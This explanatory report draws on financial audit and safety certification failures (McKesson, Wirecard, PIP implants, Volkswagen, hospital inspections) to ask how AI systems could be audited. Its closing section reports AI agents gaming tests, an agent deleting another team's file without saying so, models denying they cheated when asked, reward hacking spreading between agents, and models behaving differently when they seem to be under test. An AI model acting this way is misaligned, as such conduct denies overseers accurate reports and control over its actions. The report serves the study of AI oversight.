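Price Waterhouse approved McKesson & Robbins's 1937 accounts, which reported assets of more than $87 million. About $19 million of these assets were fictitious: $10 million of inventory, $9 million that customers supposedly owed, and $75,000 in a bank. These figures come from the 1940 findings of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reprinted in its *Accounting Series Releases* (1968).

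McKesson's president, Frank Donald Coster, was really Philip Musica, who had already been convicted of commercial fraud. Musica and three brothers, who also used false names, invented a trade in raw drugs. On paper, the company bought the drugs from five Canadian suppliers, which stored them in their own warehouses. An agent sold them abroad, and a Montreal banking firm collected the money. The suppliers, the agent and the bank were all fictitious or fronts.

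The 1937 audit took 21,000 hours, according to a letter the American Institute of Accountants (1939), a national professional body, sent its members. The auditors compared prices with invoices and trade journals, and customers' balances with shipping notices and statements from the bank. The records all agreed because the brothers had arranged for forged documents throughout. Time's *Price, Water-house Pays* quotes a Price Waterhouse employee who exclaimed on hearing of the fraud, "Why, that's the best-run department in the business."

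The SEC disagreed with people who concluded that the auditors should have checked every transaction instead of a sample, because the same staff would only have read more forgeries. Similarly, an auditor who read every test report for the invented hiring tool, instead of a few, would see a tiny age gap each time. The McKesson auditors needed evidence from another source. Until mid-1935, the drugs were supposedly in McKesson's own plant in Connecticut, where an auditor could have asked to see them.

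Letters from outsiders did not help the auditors because the outsiders were part of the fraud. The Canadian suppliers posted inventory confirmations directly to the auditors, but these were also forged. The auditors also confirmed the balance at the Montreal bank. The SEC concluded that auditors should have used independent methods to establish whether these firms were reliable.

Musica also influenced what the auditors examined. *McKesson & Robbins* (Baxter, 1999) reports that when Price Waterhouse accepted the audit in 1924, it agreed not to inspect inventory or write to customers about their debts. Musica later asked the auditors again not to write to customers. The auditors spent only about 3% of their time, or about 630 hours, on the two units that held roughly 30% of the company's reported assets, including all the fictitious ones.

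Price Waterhouse argued that no practical audit could detect a conspiracy led by a company's president, and that such cases were too rare to justify the cost of trying. The SEC accepted that the firm had largely followed the procedures then considered mandatory. But it found that the auditors had missed many warning signs over 14 years, and that an audit should catch an overstatement this large. Price Waterhouse later returned more than $500,000 in fees.

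### Auditors start to look at the goods

The accountants changed their rules before the SEC finished its report. Their new policy, reprinted in the American Institute of Accountants' *Statements on auditing procedure, no. 1-24* (1948), applied wherever it was "practicable and reasonable". If inventory was a material part of the accounts, the auditor had to be present when the company counted it and could ask for test counts. If customers' debts were a significant share of assets, the auditor had to confirm them directly with the customers. For goods in an outside warehouse, the auditor could accept written confirmation from the warehouse, but had to inquire further if the amount was large.

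Auditors did not have to count everything themselves and mostly watched the company's staff do it. This is weaker evidence than an independent count, but it would have exposed an empty warehouse. The Institute also stressed that accountants were not expert appraisers. An auditor could see that a barrel was there without knowing whether its contents were worth the stated price. Some clients therefore hired specialists. Time reported that the directors of Schenley, a distiller, paid consulting engineers to inspect $44 million of inventory. An accounting firm that audits AI similarly needs engineers.

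The new steps made audits more expensive, as the Institute had warned. But because they applied to the whole profession, a firm could no longer easily undercut its competitors by skipping them.

The profession was less strict about disclosure. In May 1939 the Institute recommended that auditors tell readers if they had omitted either step. By September it had dropped this advice for cases where the auditor had no reservation about the accounts, because readers had mistaken such notes for warnings. In 1940 the SEC instead recommended that auditors name any generally accepted procedure they had omitted and explain why. California's new requirement that AI auditors disclose material gaps in evidence or access is closer to the SEC's view.

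### Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion

Wirecard was a German payments company in the DAX 30, an index of the country's leading listed companies. On 22 June 2020 it announced that €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold in escrow accounts was missing, according to ESMA, the EU's securities markets regulator. It filed for insolvency that month, owing creditors almost $4 billion.

EY had approved Wirecard's accounts for years. The *Financial Times* reported in June 2020 that, for more than three years, EY had failed to ask a Singapore bank about accounts that supposedly held up to €1 billion. EY had relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee. Asking the bank directly would probably have exposed the false balances much earlier.

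Direct contact with banks helped expose the fraud in 2020. By then Wirecard claimed that the money was in two banks in the Philippines, but both said that Wirecard was not a customer and that documents suggesting otherwise were false. EY then refused to approve the 2019 accounts. Wirecard reported signs that someone had sent EY false confirmations of these balances, as the McKesson fraudsters had done. An auditor therefore has to find the bank's contact details independently, because a fraudulent client can supply false ones.

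Germany's audit regulator, the AOB (2023), found breaches of professional duty in EY's audits of Wirecard for 2016 to 2018. EY said the hole in Wirecard's accounts resulted from a sophisticated global fraud, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported. The regulator fined EY €500,000 and banned it for two years from new audits of companies "of public interest", though EY could renew existing contracts (Accounting Today's *EY Germany handed two-year ban after audit failures*). The ban covered all listed companies and most banks and insurers. Five individual auditors faced fines of between €23,000 and €300,000, according to Compliance Chief 360's *EY Germany Fined Over Wirecard Audits*. Another seven gave up their licences, which ended the cases against them.

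EY's fine was less than 0.03% of the missing money. The ban and the loss of clients probably mattered more to the firm, since large German institutions such as Commerzbank decided to use other auditors.

### What auditors must now confirm

American auditors have had to confirm customers' debts since 1939, but the PCAOB did not add a specific requirement for cash until 2023. According to the PCAOB, its new standard, AS 2310, replaced one more than 30 years old and applies to financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025. The standard would not have governed EY's audits of Wirecard for German investors.

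An auditor checking cash held by a third party must either get confirmation from that party or directly access information that a knowledgeable outside source maintains (Journal of Accountancy's *New PCAOB standard addresses confirmation in audit*). For example, the auditor could view the balance in the bank's own system. A screenshot from the client would not meet this requirement. The PCAOB standard also covers electronic confirmations and the intermediaries that now handle many of them.

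A similar rule for AI could require auditors to query the deployed system themselves instead of accepting a file of outputs from the company. They would still need to confirm that the system they queried was the deployed one, just as a financial auditor needs to confirm that a reply came from the bank.

### Enron and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

More confirmation letters would have done little to prevent the failure at Enron, because its auditor, Arthur Andersen, already knew about many of the transactions that kept debt off Enron's books and accepted Enron's accounting for them. In 2001, Andersen removed a technical specialist from the Enron account after Enron complained about the specialist's objections.

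Enron paid Andersen, which collapsed in 2002, roughly $52 million for auditing and consulting. This was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but the partners in Andersen's Houston office had more at stake in keeping the client. In *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*, PCAOB chairman Demetrios Logothetis cites reports that stronger personal incentives for partners and greater independence for local offices had made it harder for Andersen to enforce its standards.

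Congress responded that year with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which barred auditors of listed companies from selling those clients several other services, including bookkeeping, the design of financial information systems and internal auditing. Auditors may still give tax advice if the client's audit committee approves. The partner who leads an audit must hand over to another partner after five years, but the client can keep the same firm indefinitely.

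The Act also took the choice of auditor away from management and gave it to a committee of independent directors. The SEC had recommended something similar in 1940, after finding that McKesson's directors rarely had any part in arranging the audit. The client still pays the fee, but the executives whose figures are being audited should have less power to dismiss the auditor.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to write standards for auditors, inspect their work and punish violations. Listed companies and broker-dealers fund the board through a compulsory fee, so they cannot withdraw their money if they dislike an inspection.

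### Do these rules improve audits?

Research on auditors' fees for consulting and other nonaudit work has produced conflicting results. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) found that companies that bought relatively more of this work from their auditor were more likely to just meet or beat analysts' profit forecasts, a possible sign of manipulation. *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?* (Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew, 2003) reexamined the question and found that such results depended on the choice of statistical method.

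In *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements*, Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) compared companies that had to correct their published accounts, a more direct sign of a bad audit, with similar companies that did not. Fees for designing financial systems or doing internal audits, both of which Congress had restricted, had no clear link with corrections. Corrections were less common among companies that paid their auditor more for tax services, and more common among those that paid more for unspecified services. Auditors may learn useful things about a client from its tax work. But companies choose which services to buy, so none of these studies can establish how consulting affects an audit.

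The evidence for changing audit partners is better. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, used Chinese records of the corrections auditors made to clients' figures before publication. Auditors made corrections more often in a departing partner's last year and a new partner's first. The departing partners may have been more careful because they knew someone would soon look at their work.

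Studies also suggest that PCAOB inspections improve audits. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. The PCAOB could not inspect some of these auditors because governments refused to let it inspect on their territory. The auditors it could inspect more often warned that a client might fail and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. However, countries that refuse inspections may differ in other ways that could explain these results.

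*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) uses the gradual introduction of inspections to compare companies before and after oversight began. Share prices reacted more strongly to unexpected profits afterwards, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. This does not directly show that the figures became more accurate.

### The PCAOB's inspection results

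The PCAOB inspected more than 200 audit firms in 2025 and reviewed parts of more than 880 audits, according to *Confidence in the Capital Markets*, a speech by a PCAOB board member. Inspectors choose audits largely by risk and mainly examine the auditor's files. They do not normally recount the inventory or write to the bank again, so they check the facts less directly than the repeated pollution measurements in Gujarat did.

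The most serious findings appear in "Part I.A" of an inspection report. They mean that the auditor did not have enough evidence for its opinion. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the share of inspected audits with such a finding:

| Audit firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
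| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The rate is higher for brokerage firms, where inspectors found faults in 66% of the audits they selected in 2025 (Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026)).

An inspection finding does not necessarily mean that the client's accounts were wrong. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit industry, notes in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* that only one of 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led to a correction of the accounts. The inspected audits are not a representative sample, however. The low number of corrections is also only partly reassuring, because an auditor who gathered too little evidence may have missed errors that nobody has found.

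EY attributes its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. In *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer, is sceptical of the Big Four's results. Their combined rate fell from 20% to 8%, when the earlier trend would have led to 14% to 17%, and Kramer puts the odds that chance explains the fall at one in 14,000. Kramer suspects that the board or the SEC may have removed findings that inspectors had proposed, but acknowledges that this is speculation, since the law keeps the process confidential. The PCAOB's chairman and the SEC's chief accountant both used to work at EY, and Kramer asks whether they stayed out of decisions about the firm.

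### A weaker overseer, and a change in what it inspects

The PCAOB has lost funding and political support. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC has since replaced all but one of its board members. The SEC also cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget by 9.4% to $362 million, as CFO Dive reported. For 2027 the board has approved a budget of $350 million, which the SEC must still approve (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). In June 2026 the PCAOB proposed dropping a requirement that the largest audit firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*.

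The PCAOB's *Draft 2026-2030 Strategic Plan Goals and Objectives* (2026) would make firms' quality-control systems the main subject of inspections, with reviews of individual audits as a supplement. Logothetis argues that inspectors currently draw conclusions about a whole firm from a small sample of its audits and test its quality control relatively little. Under the new approach, they would still read audit files, partly to see whether the quality-control system works in practice.

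The board member who gave the inspection figures supports more attention to quality control but hesitates to move entirely away from the present approach. The PCAOB speech suggests that reviews of individual audits may have done the most to improve audit quality. AI auditors face a similar choice between examining how a company manages its models and testing what the models do.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

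Financial accounting has settled rules, so McKesson's $10 million of nonexistent drugs was an error by any accounting standard, and the auditor could express it in dollars and compare it with total assets. The limit for an AI hiring tool may depend on the company. An auditor who finds an eight-point age gap can call it a violation because the company set a limit of two points, but another company might set a limit of ten, or none.

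An auditor can confirm a company's bank balance with a letter from the bank, which keeps its own record of the money. Usually no outsider has a comparable record of how often an AI system makes mistakes, so someone has to measure them, and a letter can't easily replace live testing. Live tests can also be cheaper to repeat than an inventory count, because an auditor can submit thousands of test CVs to a hiring system, while counting inventory can mean closing a warehouse.

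In the United States, investors who buy newly issued securities can also sue the auditor over false accounts in the offering documents, without proving that the auditor meant to deceive. The auditor's main defence is that it investigated reasonably, which gives it a reason to check facts before it signs. This pressure varies by country. When EY audited Wirecard, German law capped an auditor's liability for negligence at €4 million per audit of a listed company. People harmed by an AI system often have a weaker claim against its auditor. A rejected job applicant, for example, did not rely on the audit to buy anything and would struggle to prove a financial loss.

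## What does safety certification show about inspecting papers and testing products?

Safety inspectors can examine a product or a building as well as the records about it, but they have missed serious dangers with both methods. A German certifier approved a breast-implant maker's quality system for years while the maker used unapproved silicone. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed laboratory emissions tests but far exceeded the legal limit on the road. A factory in Karachi received a safety certificate three weeks before a fire killed more than 250 people there. Research on hospitals provides broader evidence on the effects of unannounced inspections.

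### Unapproved silicone in PIP's implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) needed approval to sell breast implants in the EU from a notified body, a certifier that manufacturers could choose themselves. PIP hired and paid the German firm TÜV Rheinland, which first approved PIP's quality system in 1997. In March 2004, after the EU had moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV also approved the design of PIP's silicone implants, based on a file that named a medical gel from the supplier NuSil.

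From October 2002, PIP filled many implants with its own cheap gel instead. TÜV made thirteen checks at PIP's premises between October 1997 and January 2010 and never found a breach of the rules, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses*. France's medical-products agency discovered the gel during an inspection in March 2010. By then PIP had sold nearly a million defective implants worldwide.

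A laboratory test of the gel in a finished implant would probably have exposed the fraud, and so would a closer look at PIP's records. PIP deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from its purchasing database but did not falsify the records of its purchases from NuSil. The database therefore showed no purchases of NuSil gel in 2004, when PIP made about 20,000 of these implants. TÜV's auditors checked the purchasing department that November. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (2023), upheld a lower court's finding that this mismatch was an obvious anomaly.

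TÜV objected that the comparison would have been hard because PIP bought many materials and made several kinds of implant. It said an auditor would have had to isolate the records for one gel and one product, then allow for old stock and cancelled orders. TÜV also argued that auditors normally check a sample of orders to see whether staff followed the purchasing procedure. But auditors cannot tell from a sample of orders that there are too few. Unlike the forged records the McKesson auditors faced, PIP's records did not agree with each other, and nobody compared them.

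The French courts identified two other checks that would have worked. PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel only when they heard that an audit was coming, so an unannounced visit would have found it. TÜV could also have asked NuSil how much gel it had delivered, much as a financial auditor asks a bank to confirm a client's balance.

### The Schmitt ruling

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008, had them removed in 2012, and sued TÜV for €40,000. The German courts noted that TÜV had visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and had never checked the company's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. Two courts rejected her claim. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU's highest court whether the rules had required TÜV to do more.

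EU rules required notified bodies to inspect the manufacturer's premises and reassess its quality system periodically, but used only the word "may" for unannounced visits and tests. In its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union therefore found no general duty to arrive unannounced, examine devices or read business records.

However, the court held that a notified body could not ignore evidence that a device might break the rules. Otherwise, its duty to withdraw undeserved certificates would be "a dead letter". Once such evidence appears, the notified body must take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court added that the checks were meant to protect patients, but left the conditions for claiming compensation to national law.

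Auditors may have to look closely to find the evidence that would oblige them to look closely. Notified bodies under the EU's AI Act will face a similar problem. So it matters what counts as evidence. TÜV argued that only facts it knew about could count. The French courts were stricter, and held that an anomaly in records the auditors had checked was enough, even if the auditors failed to notice it.

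### A long dispute over compensation

French courts took ten years to settle whether TÜV was liable. A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, but an appeal court disagreed. The Cour de cassation quashed the appeal ruling in 2018 and sent the case to Paris, according to the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021). In January 2021, another appeal court in Versailles found that TÜV had done nothing wrong.

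A month later, the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence upheld two more judgments against TÜV. It accepted claims from 13,456 women and rejected those of 6,205 others whose documents did not show that they had the certified model (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021)). In May 2023 the Cour de cassation confirmed that TÜV had failed in its duties and overturned the Versailles ruling. But it quashed part of the Aix judgment, which had held TÜV responsible from April 2001, before the fraud began. An appeal court in Lyon had to reconsider that part.

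The Aix court awarded one group of 13 victims an average of €16,555 each, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). If all 13,456 women received that amount, TÜV would owe about €223 million, more than 400 times EY's fine over Wirecard. A certifier that expects to pay damages this large has a much stronger reason to test, although TÜV's auditors could not have known the amount when they visited PIP.

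TÜV maintains that it followed the rules. In TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal*, its lawyer says "it was not its role to track down the fraud". PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, received a four-year prison sentence for offences that included defrauding TÜV, but TÜV was still liable for missing the fraud.

### Surprise visits and sample tests

The EU changed its approach to inspections before the courts had finished. *Commission Recommendation of 24 September 2013 on the audits and assessments* (2013) advised notified bodies to make unannounced visits to manufacturers and, where appropriate, their most important suppliers. MedTech Intelligence quotes it as recommending visits at least once every third year. The notified bodies later agreed on guidance for testing products during these visits.

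Under the recommendation, which did not bind notified bodies, EU states were to consider whether a body was ready to make surprise visits before designating it or renewing its designation. Under the EU's Medical Devices Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, notified bodies that audit a manufacturer's quality system must make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. During the visit they must test a sample of devices, or a sample from the production process, against the approved documentation. They can also take devices from the market.

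Five years is a long interval between surprise visits, but PIP's fraud lasted more than seven, so this schedule would have produced at least one while it was going on. The EU changed what inspectors must do, but the manufacturer still chooses and pays the notified body. The Gujarat experiment changed both what inspectors did and who hired them.

### Volkswagen's predictable test

Before 2015, regulators judged a new car's emissions mainly from laboratory tests, in which the car ran on rollers and followed a fixed schedule of speeds. Carmakers ran or paid for most of these tests. In the United States, the regulator repeated the tests on about 15% of vehicles, according to a comparison by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group (ICCT, 2015). European authorities did not repeat the tests.

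The ICCT paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure the exhaust from diesel cars on the road, on a budget of about $69,000 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016). Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) fitted three cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them on set routes chosen to represent driving conditions in major US cities. One car also travelled nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, mostly on highways. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S* explains that two of the three cars were also tested in the California regulator's laboratory for comparison.

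The two Volkswagens met the legal limit for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times that limit and the other 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software that detected the laboratory test and fully reduced pollution only during the test.

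The official test used the real product but still failed to detect the excess emissions, because Volkswagen knew exactly what the test would involve. An independent laboratory that repeated it would have obtained the same passing result. Similarly, if an auditor submitted the same test CVs every year, the vendor of the invented hiring tool could adjust it to treat those CVs fairly.

The road measurements showed the excess pollution but not its cause. After the study appeared in May 2014, regulators spent more than a year questioning Volkswagen and running further tests before the company admitted what it had done. The study tested three cars, which was enough to justify an investigation but too few to describe a whole market.

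An EU working group was already preparing a road test for car emissions in October 2014, before Volkswagen's fraud was exposed. That month, ICCT (2014) published data from 97 road trips by 15 diesel cars, most of it supplied by the group's members. Since September 2017, new models have had to pass a test on ordinary roads, with traffic, temperature and driving style varying within set limits. At first, the rules allowed cars to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit of nitrogen oxides on the road. A car that met this looser limit would still pollute far less than one that passed only in the laboratory.

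### A certified factory in Karachi

On 20 August 2012, the Karachi garment factory Ali Enterprises received a certificate under SA8000, a standard for working conditions that covers fire safety. On 11 September, a fire there killed more than 250 workers. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Inspectors Certified Pakistani Factory as Safe Before Disaster* reports that the windows were barred and only one exit was open.

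The Italian company RINA had issued the certificate. Factories that want SA8000 certification normally hire and pay the certifier themselves. Social Accountability International, the non-profit that owns the standard, got much of its funding from corporations, according to Pakistan Today's *Inspectors certified factory as safe before disaster*. But the factory had also passed checks arranged by a customer, the German retailer KiK. KiK says in *Factory Fire in Karachi* (2014) that an independent auditor audited the factory four times, most recently in December 2011, until no fire-safety problems remained. Having the buyer arrange the audit therefore did not prevent the disaster either.

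Accounts of what RINA examined differ in emphasis. *Italy-based firm under fire for Karachi factory disaster* (Zaheer, 2012) describes SA8000 as an audit of policies, procedures and documents. But two inspectors visited the factory, so they had a chance to look at the exits.

RINA says the factory complied with the standard when it was audited, about two months before the fire, and that photographs taken afterwards show very different conditions. This is possible, since a manager can unlock a door for an inspector and lock it again the next day. The explanation is less convincing for barred windows, which are harder to change. If RINA is right, the audit accurately described the factory on the day of the visit, but buyers assumed it also applied to the months that followed.

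Social Accountability International opened an investigation into RINA's audit and the reasons for the deaths. The Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time line for the Ali Enterprises case* cites a later computer simulation of how safety failings prevented workers from escaping in time. The campaign group is a critic of the auditing industry, but a Pakistani labour campaigner quoted in Dawn's *Baldia factory fire, 2012* also blamed the building, saying that the owners stored chemicals in the basement and that the exits and windows were sealed.

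In 2020 a Karachi court found that the fire was arson and sentenced two men to death and four gatekeepers to life in prison. Even if the fire was arson, workers still needed a way out. RINA says that the organisation that accredits SA8000 certifiers significantly revised the standard after the fire, especially on fire safety.

### Unannounced inspections at hospitals

The Joint Commission accredits American hospitals and charges them for it. Its inspections have been unannounced since 2006. Inspectors arrive every 18 to 36 months and watch how staff follow procedures, from handwashing to note-keeping. Hospitals that do badly can lose their accreditation.

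*Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) tested whether fewer patients died when inspectors were present. The study used records of patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, at 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012. It compared about 245,000 admissions during inspection weeks with 1.46 million in the three weeks before and after. The table shows the share of patients who died within 30 days of admission.

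| Hospitals | Surrounding weeks | Inspection weeks | Difference after adjusting for patients' characteristics |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7.21% | 7.03% | 0.12 points lower |
| Major teaching hospitals | 6.41% | 5.93% | 0.38 points lower |

The overall effect was about one fewer death per 830 patients, or roughly 290 among everyone admitted during the inspection weeks. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.01 to 0.22 percentage points, or about 25 to 540 fewer deaths. To see whether chance could explain the result, the researchers randomly reassigned the inspection dates 1,000 times. The real decrease was larger than 99.5% of the changes calculated with the random dates.

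The cause of the lower death rate is unclear. Infections and the other measures of patient safety in the study did not improve significantly, so the inspectors' specific checks probably do not explain it. The effect disappeared soon after the inspectors left, and the researchers suspect that staff were generally more alert because someone was watching (Miller, in *Under Scrutiny*).

A surprise visit may still show auditors better conditions than usual, because hospital staff notice inspectors as soon as they arrive. The study did not measure whether the inspectors missed any faults as a result. Software auditors can sometimes avoid the problem by testing through an ordinary customer account, so that nobody at the company knows which requests are part of the audit.

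A Danish experiment tested more directly whether surprise inspections find more problems. Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017), in *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*, randomly assigned 12 public hospitals to unannounced inspections and 11 to announced ones. Every hospital received a date for an announced visit, but inspectors came to the unannounced group about three months early. They assessed 113 indicators, such as compliance with patient-safety standards.

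Full compliance was 0.6 percentage points lower at the hospitals with surprise visits, a difference that chance could easily explain. The confidence interval includes differences of up to 2.5 points but excludes the 5 points the researchers had expected.

This is good evidence that surprise makes little difference in some systems. However, the results could not affect a hospital's accreditation and the public would not see them, so hospitals given notice had little reason to prepare. PIP, by contrast, had a strong reason to hide its gel. Surprise inspections are likely to matter more when an organisation has something to hide and could lose its certificate. Australia has since made short-notice assessments compulsory for all its hospitals, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety*.

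### Sound audits attract little attention

PIP's auditors could have found the fraud in documents, but to catch Volkswagen, regulators needed to test its cars differently. Both companies could prepare for the checks, because PIP knew when the auditors would come and Volkswagen knew how its cars would be tested. Inspectors can make such preparation harder by varying the timing and content of their checks, and by comparing the results with information from outside the company.

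But we cannot use these cases to estimate how often certification fails, since they became famous only because it failed. Suppose a certifier visits 1,000 factories, of which 100 have locked exits. It gets 80 of them to unlock the exits and misses the other 20, one of which later burns down. Newspapers report the fire, but not the 80 factories that became safer or the other 19 that are still dangerous. A few well-known disasters can therefore make certification look worse than it is or hide how often it fails.

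Comparing certified organisations with uncertified ones avoids part of this problem, and researchers have often done this with hospitals. A review of this research, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, found 24 studies of patient outcomes. Fifteen reported benefits from accreditation, five found no benefit, and no study found overall harm. The evidence for lower death rates came from only two programmes, the Joint Commission's and Denmark's, so it may not apply to others.

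In *Comparison of Major Clinical Outcomes between Accredited and Nonaccredited Hospitals*, heart-attack patients at accredited hospitals were somewhat less likely to die within 30 days, but they did not go home sooner or return to hospital less often. Better-run hospitals may be more likely to seek accreditation, which could explain the lower death rate.

*Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* followed the same hospitals over time, with a comparison group, and found no significant improvement in effectiveness, efficiency or safety after accreditation. Deaths in hospital may even have increased. The researchers suggest that accredited hospitals may have started to receive sicker patients, but deaths from heart attacks also rose, and those patients were already seriously ill.

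## What can live testing miss, and what do documents show that it cannot?

Live testing is the most direct way to learn how an AI system behaves, but it can miss rare failures and behavior that appears only in conditions the auditor did not try. It also can't show how a company trained the system or why managers released it. To learn those things, auditors need records and staff who can explain them.

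### Cheating that only a test would reveal

On 1 December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how models behave in its safety tests. One of its benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the benchmark covers 20 models and 25 scenarios, and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared software cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

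OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Among Google's models, Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. An auditor who reviewed Google's policies would probably have read much the same documents for all three models, and could not have learned about these differences from those documents.

The estimates are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%, so the benchmark can distinguish the best models from the worst but not from their close rivals. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so it benefits when companies take such tests seriously.

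Cheating can also distort tests of skill. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that the security firm Dreadnode gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks and checked the record of every attempt. The models passed 41.5% of the time, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating. Someone who looked only at the scores would have overestimated their skill by more than half. Even a live test therefore involves some document review, because the auditor has to read the record of what the models did.

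Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable way to find out. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in every capability evaluation the institute examined. When its researchers questioned the models afterwards, the models often failed to admit cheating, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

### How many clean runs are enough?

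Suppose a system fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and each run is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, the same 95% upper bound as for KPMG's 900 tests.

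| Runs without a failure | Claim the result supports | Chance of a clean result if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | Fails less than 1 time in 100 | 97% |
| 3,000 | Fails less than 1 time in 1,000 | 74% |
| 30,000 | Fails less than 1 time in 10,000 | 5% |

An auditor who stops after 300 runs will almost certainly miss a failure that happens once in 10,000 uses. If customers use the product a million times a day, that failure will happen about 100 times a day. A single failure during the test raises the number of runs needed to support "less than 1 in 10,000" to about 47,000.

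Whether this is affordable depends mostly on who or what judges the results. A program can compare 30,000 scores from a hiring tool in seconds. If a doctor needs ten minutes to check each summary of a patient's record, 300 summaries take 50 hours and 30,000 take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work.

### Why real use breaks the assumptions

The bound applies only if the test cases are a random sample of real use. Suppose one in 50 applicants has a career break and the invented hiring tool wrongly rejects all of them. If none of the auditor's 300 test CVs includes a career break, the result will support a failure rate below 1% when the real rate is 2%. The bound is even less reliable against attackers, because they search for inputs that cause a failure and then reuse them.

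An auditor also can't assume that earlier clean runs still count after the system is updated. Customers can change the system too, for example by connecting an agent to their email, which gives the agent new ways to do harm. The wording of the instructions also matters. When Dreadnode told its models not to cheat and warned them of the consequences, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more.

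Results for a model without its safeguards may not apply to the public version either. Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* notes that many of the models that attacked real targets in 2026 had their usual cybersecurity safeguards switched off, and that the public versions would almost certainly refuse similar requests.

Agents that work together influence each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Cheating spread even when an AI reviewer rejected it. After seeing a teammate's cheat rejected, 34% of agents cheated. An auditor who tests agents one at a time could therefore measure a low rate of cheating in a system that cheats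 often when deployed as a team.

Some models show signs of knowing when someone is testing them, according to passages from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026). Models may also answer differently depending on who seems to be asking. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment in which Transluce gave models the same tasks but changed the user's apparent identity. The effects were small on average, but models answered more cautiously when the user appeared to be an AI lab employee. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the effect harder to detect.

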